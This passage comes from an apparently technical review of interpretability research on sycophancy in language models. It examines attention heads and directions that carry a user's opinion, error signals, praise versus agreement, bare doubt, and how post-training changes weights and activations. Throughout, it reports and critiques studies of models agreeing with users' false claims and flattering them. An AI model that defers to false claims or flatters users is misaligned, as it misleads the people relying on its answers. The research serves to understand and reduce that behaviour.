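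An MLP matrix is harder to place in this route, because an MLP layer can't move an opinion from one position to another, and MLP layers had little effect in the persuasion experiments. But weight editing could reveal a dependence that patching misses. Patching in an output from the plain run changes only what differs between the two runs. If an MLP layer writes nearly the same vector with and without the opinion, patching it has little effect, even if the opinion heads can't work without that vector. Compressing the layer's matrix weakens the vector in both runs and could disable those heads.

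In that case the matrix would be necessary for deference without carrying the opinion. The matrix could also strengthen the opinion after the heads have passed it on, or favour the suggested letter more directly.

Two experiments could distinguish these possibilities. If the matrix carries the opinion, patching its output from the plain run into the opinion run should restore the correct answer. If it lies on the same route as the opinion heads, compressing it after disabling those heads should have little further effect. A large further drop would suggest a second route or general damage.

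Results from Mistral-7B-v0.3 weakly suggest that a model with no dominant opinion head may also have no dominant channel. Noël's edit failed only in this model, and Chen and colleagues found that its opinion signal was spread over more heads than Llama's. But one model can't establish the connection, and a broad set of heads could just as well depend on a single matrix.

### In what sense deference is copying

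When a model answers a multiple-choice question, its retrieval heads copy a letter from the list of options, whether the answer is right or wrong. The user's opinion changes which letter they copy.

Free-form questions are closer to ordinary copying, because the wrong answer appears in the user's remark and the correct one appears nowhere in the prompt. In the TriviaQA experiment, however, the suggested answer was the model's own second choice, so the user's opinion could also have strengthened an answer the model had already partly retrieved from stored knowledge.

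Copying the literal token can't be the whole mechanism, since mostly the same heads carry an opinion that describes an option without naming it. In all three models, opinions that described an option also changed the answer on a larger share of questions than opinions that gave its letter. This comparison is imperfect, because a phrase such as "the lightest and most abundant element" supplies a fact as well as a preference and may make the option sound more plausible.

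Chen and colleagues also checked whether opinion heads are just induction heads, using Olsson and colleagues' two criteria, prefix matching and copying. None of the top ten opinion heads in Llama passed both tests. Five of the top twenty in Mistral and three in Gemma passed the prefix-matching test, but none of these raised the logit of the token they attended to, as copying requires.

This rules out heads that copy the user's letter straight to the output, but not heads that find the opinion by induction and pass it on in another form. Opinion heads would score low on the second test in any case, because it measures a head's direct effect on the logits and these heads write a signal that later layers still have to process.

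It is less certain whether the signal contains the answer itself, such as the idea of Saturn, or a reference, such as "the option the user named". To test this, Chen and colleagues took a head's output from one TriviaQA question and patched it into an unrelated question. Outputs from retrieval heads clearly raised the probability of the first question's wrong answer, while outputs from opinion heads had about a fifth of that effect. The researchers conclude that opinion heads carry a reference, which means little outside its own prompt.

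The experiment shows that the signal depends on its context, but it doesn't quite show that the signal lacks content. Suppose the head carries the idea of Saturn, and later heads use it to search the prompt for a match. If the signal were patched into a question about something else, the search would find nothing, and the patch would fail just as it would if the head carried only a reference. The heads that copy words by meaning, identified by Feucht and colleagues, could be involved, and a simple next step would be to measure how much they overlap with the opinion heads.

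Shapira and colleagues describe deference more broadly, as a case of in-context updating, in which a model revises its answer in light of new information and gives the user's word too much weight. When they removed the 1,000 weights to reduce sycophancy, the models also became less responsive to experts, reference works and tool results, which supports this view. A separate search for weights behind updating from reliable sources found about a third of the same 1,000, whereas repeating the sycophancy search with fresh examples found 70 to 85% of them. This suggests that the two behaviours share some weights and probably also have some of their own.

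With these weights removed, the models could still learn arbitrary labels from a few examples, which also requires fetching information from earlier tokens. The weights appear to affect how much a claim about the answer influences a model's output much more than its general ability to copy.

If that is right, reducing deference may also make a model resist correction. After the edit, models that had started with a wrong answer were less likely to accept a correct one from a reliable source. The commercial models varied in the same way without any editing. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's answer in 21% of cases and a credible source's answer in 27%, while Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 78% and 98%. The suggested answer was correct in half of the cases. Disabling the opinion heads in Llama could have a similar effect, but Chen and colleagues did not measure this, since every opinion in their ablation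 tests was wrong.

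## Whether different kinds of deference share one mechanism

In Llama-3.1-8B, a few opinion heads carry a wrong answer that the user has named. Users also pressure models by questioning an answer without offering another, asking the model to confirm something false, or wanting it to share their tastes. If one mechanism produces all these kinds of deference, a developer could reduce them with a single edit. If there are several mechanisms, an edit against one kind could leave the others unchanged or make them worse.

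Whether two kinds of deference share a mechanism again depends on the unit of analysis, because they can use the same attention heads but different directions, or different heads that write to the same direction.

### Agreeing with a false claim and judging one

The broadest evidence for a shared mechanism comes from *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, in which Pandey compared two tasks in twelve open-weight models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. In the agreement task, the user states their belief about the answer to a trivia question and asks, "Am I correct?" In the judging task, the model must say whether a statement is true or false, and the prompt doesn't mention anyone's belief.

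For each task, Pandey used 200 pairs of prompts, one with a wrong answer and one with the right answer, and scored every attention head at the last token:

importance = ‖average output with a wrong answer − average output with the right answer‖

The bars show the length of the vector. A head scores highly if its output depends strongly on whether the answer is wrong. The two tasks used different questions, so particular names or facts can't explain why a head ranks highly in both.

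Pandey then compared the top K heads in the two rankings, where K is the square root of the number of heads, rounded up. Two unrelated rankings would share about one top-K head by chance. The table shows five of the models.

| Model | Heads | Top heads compared | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 208 | 15 | 13 (87%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,024 | 32 | 21 (66%) |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 1,600 | 40 | 16 (40%) |
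| Llama-3.1-70B | 5,120 | 72 | 57 (79%) |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 5,120 | 72 | 48 (67%) |

The shared fraction ranged from 40% to 87% across the twelve models, with a median of 67%, and did not clearly decline in larger models. In seven models, Pandey added a third task that told the model to lie. Between 25% and 74% of the top heads for lying were also top heads for agreement. This comparison is less well controlled, because the prompts also differed in whether they described the assistant as honest or dishonest.

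When Pandey set the 13 shared heads in Gemma-2-2B to zero, agreement with false claims rose from 28% to 81%, while accuracy on the judging task went from 69% to 70%. The heads therefore seem to reduce agreement by signalling that the claim is wrong. The stable judging accuracy is surprising because the same heads also rank highly for that task. Other parts of the model may be able to judge a statement without them, in which case the heads are active in both tasks but needed only to limit agreement.

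### What the controls rule out

Heads in some layers might write large vectors on any task, which would make two rankings look alike. Pandey checked this by shuffling the heads within each layer, and the real overlap far exceeded the shuffled one in all eight models tested. In Gemma-2-2B, a different factual task that still required a judgement of correctness shared 13 of the top 15 heads with agreement. When the task did not require that judgement, the overlap fell to 5, which is still about five times chance, so some heads are probably active in almost any task.

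Another control compared the shared heads with random heads whose output weights were equally large. In Gemma-2-2B, zeroing the shared heads shifted the balance between agreeing and disagreeing by 3.91 logits, compared with 0.61 for the matched heads. In Mistral-7B the shifts were 0.45 and 0.31, so the choice of heads mattered much less there.

The importance score has a more basic weakness: a head can write different vectors for right and wrong answers even if no later part of the model uses the difference. Pandey therefore ranked the heads again in three small models by their effect under activation patching. The two tasks shared 11 of the top 15 heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 10 in Gemma-2-2B, but only 3 in Llama-3.1-8B. Three is well above the 0.2 expected by chance, but is much weaker evidence for a common mechanism than 21 out of 32. Path patching, which measures the effect of a single connection,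 gave strong support in two models, where the effects of individual connections on the different tasks correlated at 0.97 or more (Gemma-2-2B) and about 0.99 (Phi-4).

The head scores don't establish Pandey's conclusion that models register the error and agree anyway. The scores are averages over all the prompts, and Gemma-2-2B disagreed with most of the false claims, so a signal that was strong only when the model went on to disagree could produce the same ranking of heads.

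A separate logit-lens analysis did divide the prompts by outcome. In Gemma-2-2B, the gap between prompts where the model disagreed and prompts where it agreed was 20.1 at layer 19, but only 8.9 at the output. Pandey takes this as a sign that the middle layers compute the correct judgement and later layers override it. But the large gap also means that the two groups of prompts already differ in the middle layers, as we would expect if the model had failed to detect the error on the prompts where it agreed.

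### Removing the heads at 70 billion parameters

In larger models, removing the shared heads no longer has a clear effect. Pandey tested the whole set of shared heads by restoring their activations from a run with the right answer and, separately, by replacing their output with its average. The table gives each effect as a percentage, with random heads for comparison.

| Model | Shared heads restored | Random heads restored | Shared heads averaged | Random heads averaged |
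|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 19.4% | 1.0% | 12.9% | 0.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 13.1% | 0.7% | −5.2% | 0.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13.2% | −3.4% | −20.1% | −3.4% |

Averaging the heads had the expected effect in Mistral-7B but not in either Llama model. Pandey attributes the Llama results to redundancy. The 57 shared heads in Llama-3.1-70B are about 1% of the total, so other parts may make up for their loss. Removing the agreement direction from the residual stream, regardless of which components wrote it, still raised agreement by 10.5 percentage points in Llama-3.1-70B and by 27 in Llama-3.3-70B. In this respect, the Llama models resemble the invented model P, whose many heads write along one direction.

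But the table fits a diffuse mechanism better than simple redundancy. If the shared heads held a full copy of the signal, restoring them should recover most of the effect, but it recovered only about 13%. The paper also reports that, per connection, the shared heads in Llama-3.3-70B restore 1,732 times as much as other heads. A ratio that large mainly shows that the other heads restore almost nothing individually. Redundancy also doesn't explain the −20.1%, since backups should leave the output roughly unchanged, not shift it in the opposite direction.

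It's also too early to conclude that these heads no longer matter at this scale. Llama-3.1-70B's agreement rate changed by 3.5 points after averaging, with a confidence interval from −10 to +17, so the effect could still be substantial. Llama-3.3-70B initially agreed with only 3.5% of false claims, so it could move a long way towards agreement without changing many answers. Setting its shared heads to zero moved its logits by 4.60, compared with 0.17 for the matched random heads. The conclusion therefore depends on the replacement value and on whether researchers count answers or measure logits.

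Heads are also only part of the mechanism in large models. Pandey ablated 16 MLP layers in Qwen2.5-72B one at a time, and 14 of the ablations changed the shared heads' output. Ablating any one of three late layers moved the answer by 2.2 to 4.7 logits but changed the heads' output only modestly, so these layers must affect agreement by other routes. However, a late MLP layer might have that much influence on any answer. The two models that show the change at 70 billion parameters are versions of the same Llama model, so other families may behave differently.

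### Why removing heads can lower deference or raise it

Disabling the opinion heads in Llama made the model defer less, while disabling the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B made it defer more. These results are compatible because the two studies used different comparisons to find the heads. Chen and colleagues compared prompts with and without an opinion, so they found heads that respond to the opinion. Pandey compared wrong opinions with right ones. The user states a belief in both of Pandey's conditions, so a head that only carries the user's preference would have similar average output in each and rank low, while a head that responds to errors would rank high.

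The next table uses invented numbers to show how both results could occur in one network. The user's opinion adds 3 to the score for agreeing, and a signal that the claim is wrong subtracts 2 on the first question and 4 on the second. The model agrees if the final score is positive.

| | Intact | Opinion heads removed | Error heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First question | +1, agrees | −2, disagrees | +3, agrees |
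| Second question | −1, disagrees | −4, disagrees | +3, agrees |

The intact model agrees with one of the two false claims. It agrees with neither when the opinion heads are disabled, and with both when the error heads are disabled. A developer who disables heads because a study has linked them to sycophancy therefore needs to know whether they carry the opinion signal or the error signal.

This account still needs a direct test. Both studies include Llama-3.1-8B, so researchers could check whether the two lists of heads differ in that model and whether removing one list has the opposite effect to removing the other. Qwen3-8B already fits the account badly, because zeroing its 25 shared heads lowered agreement by 61 points. But that model had agreed with every false claim and scored 50% on the judging task, which is no better than guessing if half the statements are true. It may have been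 giving the same reply to nearly every prompt, in which case the result is weak evidence about error signals. The result still shows that heads chosen by this method don't always restrain agreement.

### Matters of taste

Pandey ranked heads by how much their output differed between agreeing and disagreeing with claims about taste that have no correct answer, such as "Pineapple belongs on pizza." In five models, far more heads than chance would predict ranked highly for taste, factual agreement and judging. But the direction for taste was nearly perpendicular to the one for factual correctness, with a cosine between -0.14 and 0.14. The directions for factual agreement and judging were much closer to each other, with average cosines of 0.43 to 0.81 across the top heads.

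This is a clear case of shared heads with separate directions, but it is weaker evidence that deference works differently on matters of taste than on matters of fact. The factual direction separates wrong claims from right ones, while the taste direction separates agreement from disagreement, so we would expect the directions to differ even if the same mechanism carried the user's opinion in both cases.

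Zeroing the heads common to all three tasks also had little effect on agreement about taste. The agreement rate fell by 6.5 points in Llama-3.3-70B and by 2 in Gemma-2-2B, although Gemma's logits moved slightly towards agreement. The rate didn't change in Qwen3-8B, which agreed every time. The heads are active on these questions, but there is little evidence that they determine the answer.

### Doubt without another answer

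A user can also challenge an answer without naming a different one. Chen and colleagues compared two replies to a correct answer. Both began "I don't think that's right," but one then named a wrong option, while the other only asked "Are you sure?" The researchers took each head's output from just before the first answer, patched it in just before the second, and measured how far the model returned to the correct option.

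In Llama-3.1-8B, the early heads' effects under the two replies correlated at only 0.27, and four heads ranked in the top ten for both. When the user named or described an answer in different ways, the top tens had shared eight heads. Chen and colleagues conclude that doubt uses a distinct set of heads. This conclusion is a little too strong, because two top tens picked at random from the 544 early heads would share only about 0.2 heads on average. However, some of the four shared heads might respond to the opening sentence, which was the same in both replies.

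Several other heads had opposite effects in the two cases, working against the correct answer after bare doubt but not when the user named an option. Probes could read the correct answer from some of them once the user had expressed doubt. Chen and colleagues infer that these heads suppress the model's first answer so that another can overtake it. This is plausible, since bare doubt offers no answer to promote, but they didn't test whether the model keeps its answer when the heads are disabled. The first answer is also already in the conversation by then, so a probe might read it from a head that only marks which answer the user has questioned.

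The copy-suppression heads in GPT-2, which lower the score of a token that the model is about to repeat, could be at most part of the explanation. The first answer was in the conversation under both replies, so something else would have to turn the suppression on only after bare doubt.

Models also differ widely in how they respond to bare doubt, which changed 38.6% of answers in Llama, 10.7% in Mistral-7B and 0.8% in Gemma-2-9B. Naming a wrong answer worked more often in Mistral and Gemma, although the comparison somewhat favours naming because a question counted if any of three wrong answers changed the model's response. Gemma-2-9B almost never yielded to bare doubt but could still yield to a named answer, so testing only one kind of pressure could be misleading.

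### Agreement and praise

People also call flattery sycophancy. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) compared praise, such as "You are brilliant", with two kinds of agreement, mainly in Qwen3-30B. They defined sycophantic agreement as repeating a user's false claim and genuine agreement as repeating a true one. Using simple arithmetic and eight sets of facts, they found a direction for each behaviour by taking differences between average activations at the end of the response.

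In layers 2 to 10, the directions for the two kinds of agreement were almost identical, with a cosine of about 0.99. The cosine fell to about 0.6 by layer 20 and 0.07 by layer 25, then rose somewhat from layer 35. The praise direction stayed nearly perpendicular to both throughout. The same pattern appeared in four other models, including one with 70 billion parameters.

The early layers therefore seem to represent agreement in general, and later ones to distinguish true claims from false ones. The model may still have only one mechanism for agreeing. By the end of the response, it has read a true or false answer, and an error signal like the one in Pandey's study could be enough to tell the two apart.

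Steering was meant to test whether the directions work independently, but a single direction for agreement would have produced the same results. Adding the direction for sycophantic agreement made the model agree with more false claims and hardly changed how often it agreed with true ones. Subtracting the direction for genuine agreement made it agree with fewer true claims and hardly changed how often it agreed with false ones. The unsteered model already agreed with all the true claims and almost none of the false ones, so strengthening a single tendency to agree could only have increased agreement with false claims, and weakening it could only have reduced agreement with true ones.

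Vennemeyer and colleagues mostly avoided this problem in another test, which used TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Without steering, 49.8% of the model's outputs agreed with a false claim and 5.8% agreed with a true one. The table shows the changes in percentage points.

| Steering | Agreement with false claims | Agreement with true claims |
|---|---|---|
| Against sycophantic agreement | −4.5 | −0.2 |
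| Towards sycophantic agreement | +2.9 | +0.1 |
| Against genuine agreement | −0.2 | −0.9 |
| Towards genuine agreement | +0.5 | +1.2 |

They calculate that steering along the direction for sycophantic agreement changed that behaviour about 26 times as much as genuine agreement. Much of that ratio comes from the different starting rates of the two behaviours. Relative to those rates, steering against sycophantic agreement cut it by 9% and genuine agreement by about 3%, a ratio of roughly 3. The same correction makes the direction for genuine agreement look more selective. Together, these results support partly separate directions, but the effects are small.

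There is better evidence that praise is separate. The unsteered model rarely repeated false claims, so steering it towards praise could easily have increased them, and steering it towards false claims could have increased praise. Neither effect was large. In Llama-3.1-8B, the effect of steering on praise was about 37 times the larger of its two side effects. A developer who trains a model to stop flattering users therefore can't assume that it will also stop endorsing their mistakes.

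### Three reasons to agree

People agree with each other for different reasons, and Jain and colleagues looked for similar distinctions in Gemma-2-9B. They wrote 948 social situations, such as one in which a doctor praises a patient who has private doubts about her treatment. They used a system prompt to make the model play one of several characters. One character agrees out of warmth, another to win approval and another to avoid conflict, while a neutral character is balanced and honest.

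The replies were hard to tell apart. A language model judge choosing among five characters named the right one 57.8% of the time and recognised the conflict-avoiding character in only 18.7% of that character's replies. But probes on the residual stream distinguished the modes perfectly from layer 14 onwards. That was the earliest layer Jain and colleagues examined, so the distinction may appear in earlier layers.

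The probe could reach perfect accuracy just by detecting which character description the model had read, because each character had its own fixed description. Jain and colleagues therefore repeated the test without character descriptions, using situations that created each kind of pressure. New probes reached 96.7% accuracy at layer 18. After a correction for a constant difference between the two settings, probes trained in one setting reached up to 81.7% accuracy in the other.

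The exact wording of the descriptions therefore can't explain the whole result. But situations that invite warmth, flattery or fear of conflict also differ in content, which a model has to represent in order to reply. The probes show that Gemma distinguishes the kinds of pressure, but they don't show that it gives in to each through a different mechanism. The study is also limited to agreeable behaviour in role play, so it doesn't measure whether the model gives up a factual answer it would otherwise get right.

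The modes had much in common. Jain and colleagues subtracted the neutral character's activations from those of each agreeable character, and the average differences had pairwise cosines between 0.63 and 0.87. Part of this similarity comes from subtracting the same baseline each time. If four vectors are unrelated and equal in length, subtracting one of them from each of the other three gives differences with pairwise cosines of 0.5. The observed values are higher, so the modes probably share a direction, but they have less in common than the raw cosines suggest.

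Adding a few directions to the neutral run recovered most of the effect for the approval-seeking and warm modes, as described earlier, but only 0.40 of it for the conflict-avoiding mode. Results for the warm and conflict-avoiding modes varied widely, with standard deviations of about 2.3, so only the approval-seeking result is reliable.

The directions may be much more necessary than the score of under 7% for removing them suggests. Jain and colleagues attribute the low score to redundancy, but it measures the change in the next-token prediction relative to the change from zeroing a whole layer, which does far more damage than switching a character off. For the warm mode, the character's prediction differs from the neutral one by about 0.11 near the end of the network, on a standard measure called KL divergence. The study's results for groups of heads imply that zeroing a layer produces a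 difference of about 1.6. Removing everything the character contributes would then score only about 7%, and the measured score was 6.3%. This estimate is rough because the figures come from different experiments.

The three modes mostly used the same attention heads. Of the 96 heads tested, 26 mattered clearly more for the warm mode, and none was specific to either of the others. Jain and colleagues describe some pairs of heads as cooperating, because removing both heads had up to 1.74 times the sum of the effects of removing each alone. But KL divergence grows roughly with the square of a small change, so two heads with equal, independent effects in the same direction would give a ratio of 2. The results are therefore weak evidence about how the heads work together, though they are good evidence that the modes overlap.

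### Whether deference depends on confidence

Different kinds of deference could still have a common cause if a model defers mainly when its confidence is low. Vennemeyer and colleagues kept only questions that their models answered with high token confidence. The correct answer had to be at least 2.7 times as likely as the next one, the preference had to hold after rewording, and at least 80% of 50 sampled answers had to be right. On those questions, Qwen3-30B almost never repeated a false claim unless the researchers steered it, whereas about half of its outputs on TruthfulQA repeated one. This fits the idea that models defer less when they are confident, but the two sets of questions differ in other ways. TruthfulQA covers popular misconceptions, and a model may repeat a false claim because it is common in the training text.

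Confidence doesn't fully protect an answer from a wrong opinion. In the study by Chen and colleagues, a wrong opinion overturned about a third of the answers that Llama-3.1-8B had kept through every swap of the options. The swaps changed only which option came first, so the model may have only narrowly preferred some of these answers.

Confidence might matter in two ways. A confident answer might survive the push from the user's opinion only because it starts with a larger gap over the alternatives. Alternatively, the network could compute an estimate of its confidence and give the user's opinion less weight when that estimate is high. The opinion heads would then write a weaker signal on those questions.

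Yao and colleagues' results favour the first account when the opinion comes in the same message as the question. Entropy neurons can't explain the protection in either case, because rescaling the logits doesn't change which answer has the highest logit.

Under the first account, if bare doubt works by suppressing the first answer, the model should switch as soon as the suppression exceeds that answer's lead over the runner-up. In the planet example, that lead is 1.25, whereas a user who names Mars, at 0.05, has to overcome a lead of 2.64. Doubt should therefore work best when the top two answers are close, and it should usually move the model to its second choice.

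Neither account easily explains why the post-trained OLMo 2 models gave up even their most firmly held answers in conversation. In Llama, mostly the same heads carried an opinion whether it came in the first message or a later one. If OLMo 2 is similar, those heads might write a much stronger signal after the model has answered, or other parts of the model might respond to the user rejecting an answer.

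Researchers could test the second account with the activation swaps that Kumaran and colleagues used on Gemma 3 27B, changing the confidence signal without changing the answer. The user would then object to the answer. If the model gave in more often after a low-confidence swap, the signal behind its stated confidence would also affect deference. If the swap changed its confidence rating but not how often it gave in, the two would depend on different signals.

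## What post-training changes in weights and in confidence

Most of the mechanisms described so far were found in finished models. To find out what post-training contributed to them, researchers compare a model before and after post-training. They can compare its weights, its activations, or its behaviour, including how confident it is.

### Few weights, but in nearly every matrix

In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared released models with their checkpoints from just before the last training stage. They found that reinforcement learning changed 5 to 30% of the weights, while SFT changed 85 to 94%. They use "reinforcement learning" broadly, to include both online methods such as PPO and GRPO, which train a model on responses it has just written, and methods such as DPO and KTO, which can learn from a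 fixed set of responses.

In a model with 8 billion weights, a change to 5% of them still affects 400 million. In one such model, Tulu 3 8B, DPO changed 18.6% of the weights, or about 1.5 billion.

These changes were spread to a similar degree across nearly every matrix in every layer, and only the normalisation weights stayed almost the same. A neuron in Llama-3.1-8B has 12,288 weights, so changing 5% of the model's weights evenly would alter about 600 in each neuron. A sparse update can therefore change every component a little, so sparsity isn't evidence of a local mechanism. Only a small part of the update may matter for a given behaviour, but counting changed weights can't show which part.

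The updates also had nearly full rank, averaging over 99% of the maximum in all four models tested. The rank of an update is the number of independent channels that must be added together to produce it, as in the earlier discussion of weight editing. Nearly full rank is not strong evidence of a distributed change, because scattered changes produce it almost automatically. In a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, changing one weight in each row and column gives full rank while altering only 0.024% of the weights, whereas a rank-one update can alter every weight.

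Mukherjee and colleagues then repeated the training while freezing all the weights that had not changed the first time. With DPO, the new model scored slightly better on average than the first (41.9% against 40.3%), and 94% of the two models' weights matched. But the frozen weights match automatically. If they made up about 81% of the model, as in the released version of Tulu 3 8B, only about two thirds of the unfrozen weights matched.

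### Rounding and the optimiser

The number of weights counted as changed depends partly on how small a difference the researcher ignores. Mukherjee and colleagues treated two values as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001. The table shows the results with a much stricter tolerance.

| Model and training method | Unchanged, tolerance 0.00001 | Unchanged, tolerance 0.00000001 |
|---|---|---|
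| Tulu 3 8B, DPO | 81.4% | 76.0% |
| Tulu 3 70B, DPO | 95.2% | 87.6% |
| DeepSeek-Math 7B, GRPO | 68.5% | 68.1% |
| Eurus 7B, KTO | 96.0% | 71.8% |
| Math-Shepherd Mistral 7B, PPO | 80.8% | 52.5% |

*The Path Not Taken* (2025) counted unchanged weights using a method designed for BF16, the 16-bit number format that most of these models use. It found that 36 to 92% of weights stayed the same after reinforcement learning, compared with 0.6 to 18.8% after SFT. The difference between the two kinds of training is therefore real, but the share of unchanged weights varies widely.

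Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, trace much of it to rounding. In their runs, about 99% of the weights received a non-zero gradient at each step, so training was pushing almost every weight. Yet about 99% kept the same 16-bit value. BF16 stores only two or three significant digits, and a change usually disappears in rounding unless

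size of change > size of weight / 256

The usual optimiser, Adam, moves a weight by roughly the learning rate at each step, which was 0.000003 in these runs. A weight of 0.02 needs a change of about 0.00008 for its stored value to change, so one step is about 26 times too small. A weight of 0.0005 needs only 0.000002, so it can change in a single step. The training software also keeps a 32-bit copy in which small changes add up, so the larger weight can eventually change if enough steps move it in the same direction.

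If this explanation is right, the sparsity should disappear at higher precision. Miahi and Belilovsky cite earlier work that found this when training entirely in 32 bits. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) also notes that 32-bit updates can change every weight.

Rounding might also explain an apparent sign of a special subnetwork. When Mukherjee and colleagues trained one model twice with different random seeds, about 60% of the weights that changed in one run also changed in the other, compared with 37% expected by chance. Because of rounding, a weight's size affects how easily it changes, and both runs start from the same weights. Some of this overlap would therefore occur even if the weights that changed in both runs had nothing to do with the behaviour.

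Mukherjee and colleagues favour a different explanation for sparse updates, which is that reinforcement learning usually trains a model on text it was already likely to write. SFT on a model's own filtered answers left about 91% of its weights unchanged, while DPO on unfamiliar responses left about 7% unchanged. This comparison relies partly on released models, whose learning rates may also have differed. The two explanations are compatible, and both imply that sparse updates aren't unique to reinforcement learning.

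The optimiser matters even more. In *Do We Need Adam?*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems using either a version of Adam or plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which moves each weight in proportion to its gradient.

| | AdamW | SGD |
|---|---|---|
| Share of weights changed | 8.7% | about 0.01% |
| Approximate number of weights changed | 700 million | 800,000 |
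| Average rank of the update, as a share of the maximum | 88% | 26% |
| Average test score | 69.5% | 70.0% |

Two training runs can therefore produce about the same improvement while changing very different numbers of weights. Even the SGD changes were spread across the layers. The study covers only tasks with automatically checked answers, so it doesn't show that SGD would work as well for training on human preferences. But the result is a good reason not to treat the number of changed weights as a property of the learned behaviour.

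### The strongest channels of an update

The effect of an update can be more concentrated than its rank suggests, because a very weak channel adds as much to the rank as a strong one. In *Preference Tuning as Spectral Update Reorganization*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied updates made with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and learns a low-rank addition to each chosen matrix. They used DPO to train one version of a model on problems that needed only short, direct answers and another version on problems that needed several steps.

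The researchers then divided each addition into its 16 strongest channels and the rest. When each part was added alone to the original model, the strongest channels produced most of the visible change in behaviour and the rest produced almost none. When they combined the strong channels from one run with the weak ones from the other, the model behaved more like the run that supplied the strong channels.

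The weak channels still mattered during training. A model that could learn only in the strong channels didn't recover the full result, especially on unfamiliar problems. Sixteen channels per matrix is also a large number across a whole model, and LoRA limits that number from the start. The result suggests that a preference update can be confined to fairly few directions within each matrix while changing many matrices. It doesn't show whether full training on deference would produce the same structure.

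### Stronger and more varied activity

Weights affect behaviour only through the activity they produce, so a small change in weights might matter more than a large one. Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry*, compared four pairs of models with about 7 billion parameters on mathematics problems that both members of a pair solved. They treated each attention layer and each MLP layer as one part, and estimated how much the loss would change if they removed the connection between two parts:

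estimated change in loss = −(gradient at the receiving part · output of the sending part)

Connections generally had larger and more evenly spread estimated effects after online reinforcement learning. In one setting on the MATH problem set, the average effect rose by 19% in DeepSeek-Math after GRPO and by 14% in Mistral after PPO, but fell by less than 1% in Qwen2.5 after DPO. Zhang, Hao and colleagues conclude that online training makes the flow of information more redundant and more flexible, and that DPO has weaker or inconsistent effects.

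The pattern is less uniform than summarised here. The average effect in DeepSeek-Math fell in three of the four settings on a second problem set, College Math. The comparison also included only one DPO pair, so the difference might come from the Qwen model or its training data. A more even spread of effects isn't by itself evidence of redundancy.

### Differences between repeated runs

A comparison of one model before and after training also can't show how much of the difference would recur. Chen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, addressed this in October 2026 by repeating the same training with different random seeds. They picked out learned features in two layers of Qwen3-1.7B and recorded the 10,000 pairs that were most strongly active together. The distance between two models is

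distance = 1 − (pairs in both lists / pairs in either list)

The table compares the distance between repeated runs with the distance from the base model to each run. A run counts as clearly different from the base model if it is further from it than any two runs are from each other.

| Training | Between repeated runs | From base to each run | Clearly different runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, 29 steps | 0.034–0.038 | 0.057–0.062 | 5 of 5 |
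| DPO, 12 steps | 0.030–0.033 | 0.032–0.034 | 3 of 4 |
| DPO, 29 steps | 0.030–0.033 | 0.032–0.036 | 1 of 4 |
| DPO, 60 steps | 0.029–0.033 | 0.032–0.037 | 3 of 4 |
| GRPO, 100–300 steps | 0.035–0.039 | 0.034–0.039 | 0 of 5 |

SFT changed the model by clearly more than the variation between repeated runs, and the same was true in Llama-3.1-8B. The change from DPO was borderline. The change from light GRPO training couldn't be distinguished from run-to-run variation, although the training did improve accuracy on its task.

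GRPO may still have made a systematic change. If each run only drifted from the base in a random direction, two runs should usually end up further from each other than from the base. For DPO and GRPO the two distances were about equal, which hints at a change that all the runs share. Chen, Le and colleagues accept that their test can't rule out such a change. The training was also very light. The SFT runs, for example, used 900 examples and adjusted parameters equal in number to 0.37% of the model's.

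With their controls, the researchers caught two other errors that a simpler comparison would miss. A small number of features received much of the total activity in the GRPO model, but the same was true in the base model, so this concentration can't be attributed to reinforcement learning. Building the lists on a different type of GPU also changed them about as much as a new random seed did. After finding this hardware effect, the researchers withdrew a claim from an earlier version of the study that DPO's effect grew with the number of steps.

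Zhang, Hao and colleagues report activity differences from single released models, so repeated runs would make their results more convincing. Even a reproducible difference may not mean that the mechanism changed. Chen, Le and colleagues found that removing features involved in the SFT change had a much larger effect than removing random features, but their tests didn't consistently show that this effect was specific to the SFT model.

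### What post-training reuses

Chen, Le and colleagues summarise three 2024 studies suggesting that fine-tuning mostly reuses what a model has already learned. Samyak Jain and others described fine-tuning on artificial tasks as learning a thin wrapper over existing abilities. Lee and others found that DPO made a model less toxic by bypassing the directions responsible for toxicity, which remained in place. Prakash and others found that fine-tuning made a model better at tracking entities, such as objects in different boxes, by strengthening a circuit it already had.

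*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, a later comparison, found that post-training largely reuses the base model's representations of facts and truthfulness but clearly changes how it represents refusal. In Llama-3.1-8B, patching located factual knowledge at almost the same layers and token positions in the base and instruction-tuned versions, with correlations of 0.98 or more. The method set the lower half of the effects to zero before computing the correlations, so they mainly show that the most important locations stayed the same. Patching activations from the base model into the tuned one usually worked, but the reverse often failed. This suggests that post-training kept the old way of representing facts and added a new one.

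The direction that separates true statements from false ones also carried over. Steering the tuned model with the base model's direction worked about as well as steering it with its own. But adding the base model's refusal direction made the tuned model refuse only 8% of harmless requests, while adding the tuned model's own made it refuse all of them. A refusal direction from another developer's SFT version of the same base model made it refuse 98%, so SFT alone can produce a direction that works in the final model.

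In *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) study how SFT and training on rewards change a model, using repetitive text and sycophancy as examples. They select neurons that predict a behaviour, find a small set of directions that describes those neurons' activity, and measure how far the directions turn during training. They report that SFT changes the directions substantially, while training on rewards mostly keeps them and changes how often or how strongly the model uses them. They propose this as a general rule.

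This fits the larger effect of SFT in the repeated runs. But the method follows only MLP neurons, so it would miss a change in the attention heads that carry a user's opinion. A lot can also change while a direction stays stable, because the signal along it can grow. Ahmad and colleagues found that post-training enlarged the true/false signal in Mistral about sevenfold.

### Why training on rewards can make a model overconfident

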